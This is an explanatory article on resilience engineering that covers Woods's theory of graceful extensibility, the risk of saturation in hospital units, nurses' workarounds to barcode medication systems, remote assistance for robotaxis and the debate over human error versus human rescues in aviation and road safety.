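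An average like this also treats every mistake as equally serious. In flight planning, saving eight minutes on many flights may not make up for sending one flight between two severe thunderstorms.

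## Graceful extensibility, the theory of how systems stretch at their limits

The experiments with unreliable advisers tested people one at a time. Outside the laboratory, someone who runs out of time or ideas can often ask for help, but whether they get it depends on how much spare capacity others have. In 2018 David Woods published the theory of graceful extensibility, a general theory of how people and organizations keep working near their limits.

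The term *graceful extensibility* combines two older ones, *graceful degradation* and software *extensibility*, according to *Resilience* (2025), a post on software engineer Lorin Hochstein's blog, Surfing Complexity. Graceful degradation is a planned step down to reduced but usable performance when parts of a system fail. Software is extensible if programmers can add functions that its authors never planned. A system with graceful extensibility goes beyond failing gently by finding new ways to keep working.

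### The two premises and the basic unit

Woods wanted to explain why some organizations adapt repeatedly while others adapt once and later collapse. He starts from two premises, "Resources are always finite" and "Change is ongoing" (*There is no escape from the adaptive universe*). One of his six requirements for such a theory, quoted in Surfing Complexity's *Plus c’est la même chose, plus ça change* (2021), is that it must show how a unit can "adjust how it adapts". For example, a hospital adapts when it opens spare beds on a busy night, and it adjusts how it adapts when it changes the rule for opening them after a bad winter.

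A *unit of adaptive behavior* is anything that can change how it works as demands change. A cell, a nurse, an intensive-care unit and a hospital are all examples, and the larger ones contain the smaller ones. *Capacity for maneuver* is a unit's remaining capacity to respond, and *saturation* is the state in which none remains.

An intensive-care unit with 12 beds and eight patients has four free beds, but it can take only two more patients if it has nurses for only ten. Woods defines the risk of saturation by comparing a unit's remaining capacity with what it needs for current and coming demands. Room for two more patients may be plenty on a quiet night but too little when three major operations are about to finish.

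### The ten statements

Woods presents ten statements, which he calls proto-theorems, as consequences of the two premises. Hochstein gives a longer and a shorter wording of each in his online notes, *resilience engineering*. Three of them are about managing the risk of saturation:

1. Every unit's capacity to adapt has a limit, and its exact location is uncertain.
2. Surprises will keep testing that limit, however well the unit handles its usual demands.
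3. Units monitor how close they are to saturation and act to keep some capacity in reserve.

Hochstein's notes add that adapting takes more work as the reserve shrinks. Admitting a patient is routine when a unit has four free beds, but it may take several phone calls and an argument when only one is left. A unit therefore has to look for more capacity while its staff still have time. Fire commanders try to keep some crews in reserve for the same reason, as Woods (2019) notes in slides for a talk on complexity.

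Three statements are about help between neighboring units:

4. No unit can always keep enough capacity in reserve by itself.
5. Some units monitor and change the reserves of others, so units can share the risk of saturation.
6. Pressure changes which goals a unit sacrifices, and when.

A unit that helps another gives up some of its own resources. A hospital ward that takes a patient early to free an intensive-care bed, for example, gives up a bed and some of its nurses' time. Such help depends on what Woods calls reciprocity, in which one unit helps now and trusts the other to help when their positions are reversed. He argues that units become less willing to do this when managers press them to meet only the standards for their own role.

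The last four are about performance near the limit and how units misjudge it:

7. A unit performs differently near saturation than far from it, and pressure to optimize undermines its ability to stretch.
8. Every unit sees the situation from its own position.
9. Any single view is limited, but people can overcome this by comparing several.
10. Units that assess their own abilities tend to get them wrong.

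In the imaginary hospital, an administrator may count 12 beds while the night nurse knows that two have no staff. They can correct the figure by talking to each other. An estimate that was right last year may also be wrong now if two experienced nurses have since left.

### What happens as a hospital unit fills up

Several of the cases behind the theory came from hospitals. In 2006 Richard Cook, a physician who often worked with Woods, published "Being Bumpable", a study of intensive care. A bumpable patient is well enough to give up a bed to someone sicker. Woods cites the study as an example of how people adapt to control the risk of saturation. The staff of the imaginary 12-bed unit, with enough nurses for every bed, might respond as follows.

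| Beds occupied | What the staff do | What they draw on |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Put the next patient in a free bed | Free beds |
| 11 | Decide who could leave first, and ask the surgeons which operations will need a bed | Senior staff's time and attention |
| 12 | Move the most stable patient to a ward to admit a sicker one | The ward's beds and nurses |
| 12, and the ward is full | Keep new patients in the recovery room or emergency department, and postpone operations | Other departments' space, and patients who can wait |

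The planning at 11 beds matters because a transfer takes time. The staff have to find a bed on the ward, brief its nurses, move the patient and clean the room. If this takes two hours and the staff start only when the thirteenth patient arrives, that patient waits two hours. A count of occupied beds does not show whether the staff have planned ahead.

When the ward is also full, the shortage moves to the emergency department. Patients who stay there because no bed is free upstairs are said to be boarding, and each one leaves one fewer place for people arriving by ambulance. Woods studied this with two colleagues in 2015. In his summary, hospital units adapt to control their own risk of saturation, even though this sometimes reduces other units' ability to adapt. The intensive-care staff may be right to refuse a patient they cannot look after properly, but the emergency department has much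 less freedom to refuse the next patient who arrives.

In 2008, Robert Wears and colleagues, including Woods, described how emergency departments cope with changing numbers of patients, up to a mass-casualty event. Woods uses the study to illustrate graceful extensibility. When working faster is no longer enough, the department shifts to a new way of working, with new resources, responses, relationships and priorities.

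### Performing well far from the limit and near it

Spare beds cost money every day, though a hospital needs them only on some days. Suppose two patients a day need intensive care on average, arriving at random, and each stays four days on average. The average demand is then *a* = 2 × 4 = 8 beds. The Erlang loss formula, which engineers developed for telephone exchanges, gives the chance *B* that a patient arrives to find all *c* beds full:

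B = (a^c / c!) ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^c/c!)

The formula assumes that patients who find no bed go elsewhere.

| Beds | Average share of beds in use | Patients who find every bed full |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 56% | 1.7% |
| 12 | 63% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 70% | 12% |
| 8 | 76% | 24% |

A manager who looked only at average bed use would prefer an eight-bed unit to a 14-bed one, because the smaller unit fills a larger share of its beds. But a patient is nearly 14 times as likely to find the smaller unit full.

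Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, argued that pressure for efficiency pushes a system toward the boundary of safe operation. According to Surfing Complexity's *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021), Woods thinks the pressure also changes how the system behaves once it reaches that boundary. Closing beds brings the unit to its limit more often, as Rasmussen would expect. If the hospital also cuts the experienced nurses who know how to arrange a quick transfer, the unit will cope worse each time.

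It is less clear that the trade-off is unavoidable. *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach* (Paglioni, Troxell and colleagues, 2026) discusses a closely related conflict between designing a system not to fail and designing it to recover. It describes this conflict as "enforced, rather than inherent", because designers create it by pursuing one goal and ignoring the other.

The hospital example partly supports them. If better treatment safely shortens the average stay from four days to three, the share of patients who find all 12 beds full drops from 5.1 to 1.1 percent, so the hospital gains both efficiency and spare capacity. But if it then closes three beds to save money, the share rises to 7.5 percent, higher than before the improvement. Woods expects organizations to do this. One of the laws in Hochstein's notes on him is that every system is "continuously stretched to operate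 at capacity". The trade-off may therefore depend more on what managers do with each improvement than on mathematics.

Units can also gain capacity by sharing the beds they already have. Two separate ten-bed units with the demand described above would each be full for 12 percent of arriving patients. If they pooled their 20 beds, only 6.4 percent would find no bed, because one unit often has room when the other doesn't. This calculation illustrates Woods's claim that units can share the risk of saturation. It assumes that patients arrive at the two units independently. During a flu epidemic both units fill up together, so neither has many spare beds when the other needs them.

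### Failures that spare capacity would not prevent

Of the three failure patterns that Woods and Branlat described, decompensation is the most closely tied to saturation. The other two can occur even when a system has plenty of capacity left.

Groups work at cross-purposes when each does its own job well but makes another group's job harder. Woods's example is opposing fire hoses. If one crew sprays water into a burning building from the front while another works its way in from the back, the first crew can drive heat and smoke toward the second. Both crews may have all the water and people they need, and sending a third might make things worse. They need someone who can see both ends of the building, or at least radio contact with each other. Boarding in the emergency department is partly a problem of this kind, but there the hospital is also short of beds.

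People can also get stuck in outdated methods. Woods's main example is the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. Foam insulation had come off the shuttle's fuel tank on many earlier flights without causing a disaster, and managers had come to discount the evidence of danger and treat the foam loss as a maintenance problem. On Columbia's last launch, a piece of foam broke a hole in the wing.

This pattern is easiest to see in hindsight. Managers who stick with a method that has worked many times are usually right, and many warnings come to nothing. A study that starts from a disaster includes only the warnings that proved correct. To show that an organization was stuck and not just unlucky, researchers also need to know how it handled the warnings that came to nothing.

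### Whether the theory can be tested

In his 2019 slides, Woods calls the theory the first comprehensive and formal account of how human adaptive systems succeed and fail, and says it predicts the effects of proposed changes. But the ten statements do not follow from the two premises alone. For example, a village parking lot with 500 spaces and 100 cars has finite resources and changing demand, but may never fill up. The conclusion that events will challenge every unit's limit also requires some changes to be large compared with the unit's capacity. That is plausible over a long enough period, but it is an observation about the world rather than a deduction from the premises.

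Whether a statement can be tested also depends on its wording. In the longer version in Hochstein's notes, the sixth statement defines adaptive capacity as the potential to adjust patterns of action for future situations, and no evidence could count against a definition. The shorter version, that pressure changes what a unit sacrifices, could be false. The tenth statement is weaker in its longer version, in which units that reflect on themselves risk misjudging their abilities, than in its shorter one, in which misjudgment is the norm. Researchers could test the stronger claim by asking units to estimate their capacity and comparing the estimates with what happens.

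Some of the theory's broader claims risk becoming circular. The abstract of a plenary lecture published by IEEE CSS, a professional society for control engineers, states that all adaptive systems at all scales must have graceful extensibility to remain viable in the long run. A supporter can infer that a company had graceful extensibility if it survives for a century, and that it had too little if it fails. The claim becomes testable only if somebody assesses the company's graceful extensibility before knowing whether it survived.

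Woods draws his cases from organizations that developed graceful extensibility and from others that lost or exhausted it before they failed. He also cites Meir Finkel's book *On Flexibility*, which compares matched cases from military history in which armies faced unexpected weapons or tactics. Matching cases is an improvement over collecting success stories, but a historian who knows which army recovered may still find flexibility in the winner and rigidity in the loser. Researchers who look for clear examples can also easily miss adaptable organizations that collapsed anyway and rigid ones that were lucky.

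A fairer test would start with a prediction. Suppose a hospital plans to close two of its 12 intensive-care beds. The Erlang formula already predicts how many more patients will find the unit full. Woods's theory gives no number, but it suggests that the emergency department will absorb much of the shortage, staff will become less willing to help other units, and managers will overestimate how many patients the hospital can take. Researchers could write these predictions down before the closure and compare the hospital with similar ones that kept their beds. Until such work is done, the theory is more convincing as a vocabulary and a source of hypotheses than as a set of laws. The vocabulary is still useful because it directs managers' attention to how much capacity is left as well as to how well things are going.

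### Measuring capacity before a crisis

Measuring the reserve is fairly easy for a machine with known limits, such as the autopilot on China Airlines flight 006. In 2016, Woods and two colleagues applied the idea to a flight-control algorithm meant to let control resume smoothly after an anomaly. In a hospital, people can move the limit by improvising. The theory is about this ability, which a count of free beds doesn't measure.

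Woods and the safety consultant John Wreathall tried another approach in 2008, borrowing the stress–strain plot from materials science. Engineers make this plot by pulling on a metal sample and recording how far it stretches under each load until it breaks. The comparison helps describe an organization that stretches easily at first and then with growing difficulty. But nobody can test a hospital by adding patients until it fails, so anyone drawing its curve has to rely on past emergencies and judgment.

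Some Internet companies do something closer to the engineer's test by deliberately causing small failures in services that customers are using. Woods argues that such events reveal the skills a team needs for larger ones, such as recognizing an anomaly, coordinating across roles and deciding which functions to protect. This gives evidence before a crisis, but engineers can only cause failures they have thought of, and a team may get better at handling those without getting much better at anything else.

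Paglioni and colleagues criticize the whole field of resilience engineering for lacking a clear, measurable basis. They list five definitions of resilience and call it "a poorly-defined characteristic that is difficult to measure". At a 2025 meeting in Colorado, people who run water, energy and transportation systems described a similar problem. They wanted resilience but struggled to turn the idea into something that could guide spending or emergency plans.

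The researchers propose a score for how well a system recovers from a failure:

ρ = (1 − q) × (1 − t_res / (t_mission − t_fail))

Here *q* is how much less reliable the recovered system is than a new one, t_res is the time recovery takes, and t_mission − t_fail is the working life that remained when the system failed. A system that recovers instantly and becomes as good as new scores 1.

Wears and Webb described a hospital computer failure that lasted 67 hours and cost close to $4 million. If the computers had five years, or 43,800 hours, of planned service left and became as good as new, the score would be 1 − 67/43,800, or about 0.998, which is nearly perfect. If the hospital had planned to retire the same computers a week later, the score would be 1 − 67/168, or about 0.60. The score would not change if patients had died because nobody carried their test results around the building.

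The definition of *q* is also inconsistent. The researchers allow *q* to be negative when a repair leaves a system better than new, but they define it as 1 minus the reliability after recovery. Reliability is a probability and cannot exceed 1, so *q* cannot be negative. They acknowledge that the formula needs validation and covers only the response to a failure, leaving anticipation and planning for later work.

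Paglioni and colleagues do not discuss Woods's 2018 theory, and a distinction he drew in 2015 answers part of the criticism. The formula measures rebound, the return to normal after a disruption, which Woods separated from the ability to stretch during one. They also object that resilience engineering focuses on returning to a single stable state. This objection fits Woods poorly, because he is interested in systems that move into a new way of working.

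Their complaint about measurement is harder to answer. In 2016 Woods defined brittleness as "insufficient graceful extensibility to manage the risk of saturation", which he called a more actionable definition. To use it, a manager would need to measure both graceful extensibility and the risk of saturation, but Woods gave no formula for either that would work in a hospital.

A hospital could start without a formula by having each unit estimate every morning how many extra patients it could take within two hours. After a few hundred busy days, researchers could check whether the estimates predicted delays and transfers better than a simple count of free beds. They would also learn how often units misjudge their own capacity. But the estimates would cover only ordinary surges in patients, and a unit that predicted those well might still not know how it would cope with three days without computers.

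## How workers quietly make up for what automation cannot do

A hospital unit's reserve is hard to measure partly because the staff may already be using some of it to make up for poor tools. Suppose the nurses on a ward give 200 doses in a shift and have to scan a barcode before each one. The scanner fails 20 times, and each failure takes three minutes to sort out, an hour in total. The nurses have 90 unscheduled minutes in the shift, so every patient still gets the right drug on time. A manager who looks only at the results will conclude that the scanner works and that the ward has time to spare.

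If the manager then cuts the spare time to 45 minutes, the nurses can no longer make up for an hour of scanner failures. They have to give some doses late or skip some checks, even though the scanner is no worse than before.

Resilience researchers see a cycle in which a tool falls short, workers adapt, and results stay acceptable. Managers then credit the tool and eventually cut the slack that let the workers adapt. Woods told Increment that nobody has to intend this.

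The cycle depends on what Woods calls the *law of fluency*, which holds that skilled adaptation hides the difficulty it overcomes. In the short video lecture *The Laws of Fluency and Stretched Systems*, Woods argues that adaptations keep a system working but can contribute to later brittleness if nobody manages them.

Researchers also distinguish *work as imagined*, the job as managers, designers and written procedures describe it, from *work as done*, what people actually do. Hospital administrators and equipment suppliers work at what the psychologist James Reason called the "blunt end" of a system. Cook and Woods explain in a chapter on human error that people at the blunt end affect safety through the resources and constraints they give to people at the "sharp end", such as nurses. The procedure on the imaginary ward requires nurses to scan 200 barcodes, but they scan 180 and find another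 way to deal with the other 20.

### Heart surgery with a new monitoring system

*Adapting to new technology in the operating room* (Cook and Woods, 1996) traces how physicians used a newly introduced computerized monitoring system in 22 heart operations, most of which involved a heart-lung machine. The system monitored patients under anesthesia and differed from the older equipment in its displays, its controls and the functions it automated.

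The new system created extra mental and physical work, which tended to come at the busiest times. Cook and Woods call this pattern *clumsy automation*. A ten-second menu search for a blood-pressure reading would matter far more while the patient was coming off the heart-lung machine than during a quiet stretch.

The physicians adapted both the computer (*system tailoring*, in Cook and Woods's terms) and their own behavior (*task tailoring*). For example, a physician might set up the screen before the operation so that nobody has to touch it later, or save typing for quiet periods.

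This is good evidence that skilled people make up for a tool's shortcomings, but 22 operations with one system cannot show how common this is. The physicians were also still learning, so some of the extra work may have disappeared with practice.

### Fifteen ways around a barcode

Hospitals use barcodes to keep nurses from giving a patient the wrong drug. The nurse scans the drug and the patient's wristband, and the computer alerts the nurse if they don't match the order. A *workaround* is an informal departure from the intended procedure that gets the job done despite a tool's shortcomings. In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008), Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues looked for workarounds at five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They made 62 structured observations, shadowed 31 nurses, interviewed staff, took part in meetings and analyzed a month of computer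 logs from four of the hospitals.

The study found 15 kinds of workaround. In seven of these, staff omitted a step, such as scanning the wristband. In another, nurses recorded a dose before the patient had taken it. In the remaining seven, staff took steps that the procedure did not allow, such as scanning copies of patients' wristband barcodes that nurses kept on clipboards, doorjambs or their own belts.

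The researchers traced the workarounds to 31 probable causes:

| Kind of cause | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | 11 | The computer cart does not fit into the patient's room |
| Task | 3 | Scanning takes longer than other methods |
| Organization | 12 | The pharmacy sends two 20-mg tablets, but the scanner accepts only a 40-mg tablet |
| Patient | 2 | The patient is asleep |
| Environment | 3 | The drug is in a refrigerator far from the scanner |

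Some barcodes were unreadable because somebody had covered them with a label reminding staff to scan the barcode.

Nurses could also override the system by recording a dose without a confirming scan. They did so for 10.3 percent of the medications they recorded (31,772 of 307,698), and they overrode the check of the patient's identity 4.2 percent of the time. These rates do not measure how often nurses dismissed a warning about a wrong drug. In about 24,600 of the medication overrides, the nurse reported only that the barcode would not scan, and about 5,100 involved a missing or damaged barcode. The nurses supplied these reasons themselves, and some may have reported that a barcode would not scan because that was an easy reason to give.

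The system also caught mistakes. In a later year at the same four hospitals, 23,828 alerts, nearly 2,000 a month, apparently led someone to change the drug or the patient. The logged month had about 38,000 overrides, or roughly 19 for every alert that changed what a nurse did. The scanners were worth having, but nurses had good reason to see a failed scan as a nuisance.

Koppel and colleagues conclude that workarounds can help patients, make no difference or endanger them. Giving an urgent drug without stopping to scan it may save a life. But a nurse who scans a copied wristband at the nursing station has checked the drug only against the copy, and may still walk into the wrong room. A nurse who leaves the cart in the hallway may not see its alarm from the bedside. The study did not measure how many errors or injuries followed.

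Some workarounds also delay repairs because the records don't show them. Staff logged equipment failures, including dead batteries, as reasons for overrides, and one hospital system replaced the batteries in all its machines. But scanning a copied wristband produces the same record as a proper check, so the people who buy the carts will not learn from the log that the carts are too big for the rooms.

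The barcode study supports the early steps of the cycle much better than the later ones. Koppel and colleagues describe the causes as "neither rare nor secret", and hospital committees discussed them routinely. At least some managers in these hospitals knew what their staff were doing and used the knowledge to change the systems and hospital policies, which reduced several of the workarounds. Inadequate staffing was one of the 31 causes, which fits the idea that cutting slack makes matters worse. But neither this study nor the operating room study tested whether managers cut slack because a tool seemed to be working.

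### Remote helpers for driverless cars

Robotaxi companies have made this kind of help an official job. When a car meets a situation its software may not handle correctly, it can send a request to a remote worker, who looks at the scene through the car's cameras and answers. In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven developers of automated vehicles how this works, and their replies are among the most detailed public accounts.

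*Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the job at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, to that of a dispatcher advising human drivers. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) rejects a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers, because those dispatchers follow a flight from start to finish. Waymo's remote agents respond to requests, usually within seconds, and then return to a pool to wait for the next one. Because they do not watch the cars, they can help only if the software detects that it might need help.

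According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the software sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation, even if it could confidently proceed without an answer. Some requests are as simple as checking whether a car is clean. In others, the agent suggests a path around an obstacle, and the software can reject the suggestion. When a car from Motional, another developer, finds a pickup area blocked, it stops and sends the agent a proposed plan. The agent can approve the plan or suggest an alternative, such as two lane changes.

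All the companies except Tesla said their remote workers do not drive the vehicles. Tesla said in its letter that its workers can take direct control as a last resort, at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February the company had used it only in training.

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent, though some of the cars would have been parked or charging. Waymo revealed at a Senate hearing that month that about half the agents worked in the Philippines. By November, the fleet had grown to 4,488 cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*), so the ratio may have changed.

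These figures give a rough upper limit on how much help the cars got. Seventy agents on duty around the clock supply 70 × 168 = 11,760 hours of work a week. Waymo was providing about 400,000 rides a week, so even agents who were never idle could have averaged only 106 seconds per ride. That rules out anything like continuous supervision. But if a typical request takes an agent 20 seconds, it still leaves time for about five answers per ride, and the true number could equally be one answer per hundred rides.

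The companies could settle the question, but all seven refused to disclose how often their remote workers help, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo argued that the number of requests would mislead because the software resolves the vast majority of them before an agent answers. That is a fair objection to publishing the number alone, but Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions ended with a person changing the car's plan, which would have corrected the impression. Waymo withheld both figures as trade secrets.

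Some of what the companies did disclose is hard to interpret. Motional reported that help with unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6 percent. Its cars now need help with a different mix of problems, but the percentages don't show whether they need less help overall. Suppose 90 of every 100 interactions had involved such obstacles. The share would fall to about 6 percent if nearly all of those cases were eliminated and the other 10 remained, but also if the obstacle cases stayed at 90 and the others rose to about 1,400.

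In 2025, the certification organization TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance program. It visited one of the company's remote centers and confirmed that the program followed an industry standard for remote assistance. Such an audit can show that remote agents give advice and do not drive, but not how much the service depends on them.

Remote assistance differs from a nurse's workaround because the companies planned it and log every session. Motional turns some of its agents' answers into training data so that its cars will need less help in future. Passengers see only an empty driver's seat, not the remote help. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports that Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks companies would earn more trust by being open about such limitations. Waymo reports far fewer injury crashes than human drivers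 have, and the cars' need for help does not show that they are unsafe.

The helpers can also be wrong. The NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote worker gave it incorrect information. The roles were the reverse of those in the experiments with flight-planning software, because here the person was the unreliable adviser and the machine made the final decision. Markey's office suggests that a slow connection may have contributed, and criticizes Waymo for a typical one-way delay of 250 milliseconds from abroad, compared with 150 from its American centers. But an agent takes seconds to review a scene and answer, so an extra tenth of a second is unlikely to matter much.

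Staffing is a more serious concern. Waymo says that its cars need help less often per mile than they used to, and that it will adjust its staffing as this continues. This makes sense on ordinary days, but a smaller staff would take longer to clear a sudden surge like the one that overloaded Waymo's remote help during a blackout in San Francisco. If 1,000 cars sent requests at the same moment and each took an agent 30 seconds, 70 agents would need about seven minutes to answer them all and 35 agents would need about 14, however few requests came in on ordinary days. Zoox's letter describes one precaution, which is to monitor how busy the remote workers are and offer fewer robotaxis when those workers are short of time.

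### Finding workarounds without punishing people

An organization that punishes all departures from procedure will mostly teach its staff to hide them. Koppel and colleagues recommend continual coaching instead and argue that following a safety rule should almost always be easier than working around it.

Managers also need to know why someone skipped a step before they can decide what to fix. *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, a research review, counted skipping an identity-band check as a workaround when the obstacle was the time it took. A faster scanner will not help if a nurse skips the same check because he has forgotten the rule. He is more likely to give the real reason if he does not expect to be disciplined.

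No single method finds every workaround. Logs miss the copied wristbands, interviews miss habits that people no longer notice, and nurses may follow the rules more closely while someone is watching, so Koppel and colleagues combined five methods. The Dutch study *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* used disguised observation in four hospitals. This probably gives a more accurate picture, but staff who find out may be less frank with the next observer.

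For The Record, a trade magazine, describes an organization whose first attempt to stop barcode shortcuts was not enough. Some staff did not think the shortcuts were a safety issue, and others believed they were already using the system properly. The organization set up teams of 12 to examine each of the five kinds of cause that Koppel and colleagues identified. The teams spent six weeks on surveys, interviews, reports and inspections.

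Designers can learn from the adjustments workers make. *Cognitive consequences of clumsy automation on high workload, high consequence human performance*, an earlier paper on new technology in heart surgery, proposes studying how people tailor a system as a way to uncover hidden parts of their work. For example, if every physician rearranges the same screen before an operation, the default layout is probably wrong.

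The robotaxi companies have an easier task because they already log the help their workers give, but they differ in how they treat mistakes. Aurora bars retaliation against employees who report safety concerns, and it may respond to an error by changing its tools or procedures. Waymo immediately decertifies an agent who makes a mistake and requires retraining before they can return. Waymo's policy is understandable when a wrong answer can send a car past a school bus, but it gives agents a reason not to mention a near miss that nobody else has noticed.

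The order of fixes also matters. If a hospital confiscates the copied wristbands before it buys carts that fit through the doors, the nurses will probably find another workaround, because they will still have patients to treat. Koppel and colleagues expect new workarounds whenever the technology or the work changes, so one round of inspections is not enough.

Managers can also track the effort behind good results. On the imaginary ward, the nurses could record how long they spend on failed scans. The manager would then see that they have 30 spare minutes in a shift instead of 90, and could compare the cost of a better scanner with the cost of an hour of nursing time.

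## Whether people are mainly a hazard or a source of safety

The nurses who bypassed barcode scanners sometimes protected their patients and sometimes put them at risk. Designers in other industries face the same mixed record, and some want to remove people from the system while others want to give them more discretion.

The case for removing people usually starts with accident statistics. *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, 2019) cites an estimate that human error plays a part in 70 to 80 percent of civil and military aviation accidents. When Uber was planning air taxis in 2016, it named pilot error as a leading cause of deaths and concluded that operators would want "full autonomy as quickly as possible". A stronger argument, which doesn't depend on the statistic, is that software doesn't drink or fall asleep, and a company that corrects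 a mistake in one car can do the same for the whole fleet. People also spend much of their effort rescuing systems from other people's errors, so removing people would eliminate some of the need for rescues.

Erik Hollnagel calls the usual approach to safety *Safety-I*, in which a system is safe when as few things as possible go wrong. He proposes adding *Safety-II*, in which a system is safe when as many things as possible go right. In this view, things go right largely because people keep adjusting their work to conditions, but nobody counts these adjustments because no incident follows. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) cites a study of more than 10 million arrivals at 32 American airports, in which only 12.4 percent of flights fully followed the published path and altitudes. The study could not establish why the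 others deviated, and some deviations may have been necessary, for example to avoid a storm.

Holbrook and colleagues compare the missing data to a problem the statistician Abraham Wald solved in the Second World War. Military planners wanted to armor the parts of airplanes where they found the most bullet holes. Wald pointed out that they were looking only at airplanes that had returned, and that airplanes hit elsewhere had been lost. Accident investigators have the opposite gap, since they know a lot about the flights that crashed and little about the ones that nearly did.

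### The 94 percent figure

People often say that human error causes 94 percent of road crashes. The number comes from a survey by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. Between 2005 and 2007, its researchers investigated 5,470 crashes at the scene, a sample weighted to represent about 2.2 million nationwide. For each crash, they identified the event that made it happen, such as a car drifting out of its lane, and the "critical reason" for that event. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2015) reports that they assigned the critical reason to the driver in 94 percent of crashes, plus or minus 2.2 points, and to vehicles and the environment in about 2 percent each.

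The researchers normally chose one critical reason per crash, often the last failure in a chain. Suppose a driver with worn tires takes a badly marked curve too fast in the rain. If the researcher chooses speed as the critical reason, the crash counts toward the 94 percent, and the tires, the road and the rain are not counted. NHTSA warns that the critical reason is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash". The survey could also easily miss vehicle faults, because the researchers inspected the vehicles only from the outside.

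Streetsblog USA's *The 94% Error* (2020) criticizes organizations that ignore this warning. A resident submitted a copy of NHTSA's brief to the Maine legislature in support of a bill. He wrote that drivers cause 94 percent of accidents and mechanical failure only 2 percent, and that no data suggest vehicle inspections make roads safer. The two pages he attached contain NHTSA's caveats about both numbers.

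Even a perfect record of causes would leave out the crashes that drivers prevented. Let E be the number of crashes that human error causes and R the number that drivers prevent, for example by braking for a child. Suppose an automated car eliminates all of E but misses a fraction *f* of the rescues and causes A crashes of its own. Replacing the drivers then reduces crashes only if

E > f × R + A

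The 94 percent figure gives E as a share of all crashes but doesn't measure the other three quantities. For example, if E = 94, A = 0 and an automated car misses 1 percent of the rescues, the car eliminates 94 crashes but fails to prevent some that drivers would have prevented. There are 10 of these if drivers prevent 1,000 crashes, and 100 if they prevent 10,000.

The share of crashes attributed to drivers can also rise without drivers getting worse. If engineers eliminated every crash caused by a vehicle or the road, drivers would account for 100 percent of the rest.

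### What airline crews deal with on ordinary flights

Airlines have better records of problems that didn't lead to accidents. In 2013 a group of regulators, manufacturers, airlines, pilots and researchers, including David Woods, published the FAA's *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG*. According to Chandra, Sparko and Kendra's *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures, Malfunctions, and Systems Not Functioning as Expected* (2023), the group studied 26 accidents and 734 voluntary incident reports. It also used audits in which trained observers ride in the cockpit on normal flights and note threats and errors.

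Aircraft malfunctions were a threat on 20 percent of the normal flights and in over half of the major incidents, but a factor in only 15 percent of the accidents. The group saw the major incidents as cases where pilots had dealt with the malfunction. On that reading, the figures fit the idea that crews usually handle such failures well. But a "threat" was anything that could complicate a flight and potentially reduce its safety margins, so minor faults could count along with engine failures.

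The same report also contains plenty of evidence that pilots are a hazard. Over 60 percent of the accidents involved an error in flying by hand, sometimes after the automation had disconnected. In roughly a quarter, the pilots had been overconfident in the automation. The group still concluded that pilots frequently reduce risks, that the aviation system relies on them to do so, and that very few sources of data record when they do.

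### Counting rescues

Jon Holbrook, a researcher at NASA's Langley Research Center, combined the 20 percent figure with accident statistics in what he called a thought experiment. Between 2007 and 2016, the world's jet airliners made 244 million departures and had 388 accidents. Holbrook attributed 80 percent of the accidents, or 310, to human error. He then assumed that pilots had managed a malfunction on 20 percent of the 243,999,612 flights without an accident.

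| | Accident | No accident |
|---|---|---|
| Attributed to human intervention | 310 | 48,799,922 |
| Not attributed to it | 78 | 195,199,690 |

The pilots' union ALPA concludes in *The Important Data You Dont See* (2024) that pilots intervened to keep flights safe more than 157,000 times for every accident to which human error contributed (48,799,922 interventions divided by 310 accidents).

The wording grew stronger as the figure was repeated. The 2013 report described malfunctions as a threat on 20 percent of normal flights. In Holbrook's slides, pilots "intervene to manage" them, and his later report with colleagues describes the malfunctions as "requiring flight crew intervention". The union then used the number to say that pilots were keeping the flights safe. If every one of these interventions had prevented a crash, one in five normal flights would have crashed without them.

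The ratio is easier to interpret as a break-even point. If more than one in 157,000 of these malfunctions would have ended in an accident without the pilots, then pilots prevented more accidents than the 310 attributed to human error. That threshold is low, and the pilots very probably exceeded it. But proposals to remove pilots would replace them with automation, so the table below shows how many of the dangerous malfunctions the automation would have to handle to match the pilots. It assumes, in the automation's favor, that the replacement would prevent all 310 accidents and cause none of its own.

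| Malfunctions that lead to an accident if nothing responds | Accidents without any response | Share the automation must handle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 48,800 | 99.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4,880 | 93.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 488 | 36% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 49 | none |

Whether automation has to be superb or merely present depends on which row is right, and neither Holbrook's data nor the 2013 report shows which one is.

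The calculation has other weaknesses, which bias it in opposite directions. It leaves out everything pilots do to deal with mistakes by controllers and mechanics or with bad weather, which the observers noted as a threat on almost 60 percent of normal flights. On the other hand, the table has no place for accidents that involve both a malfunction and a human error, such as the loss of Air France flight 447.

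It is also hard to judge which problems automation could have handled. Crews deal with many malfunctions by following a checklist, and software can follow some checklists too. The evidence that people add safety is strongest where no checklist fits. In 2009 US Airways flight 1549 lost thrust in both engines after hitting a flock of birds, and the captain ditched in the Hudson River. The NTSB concluded that ditching gave those aboard a better chance of surviving than trying for an airport. The airplane's automatic protection against too high an angle of attack also helped.

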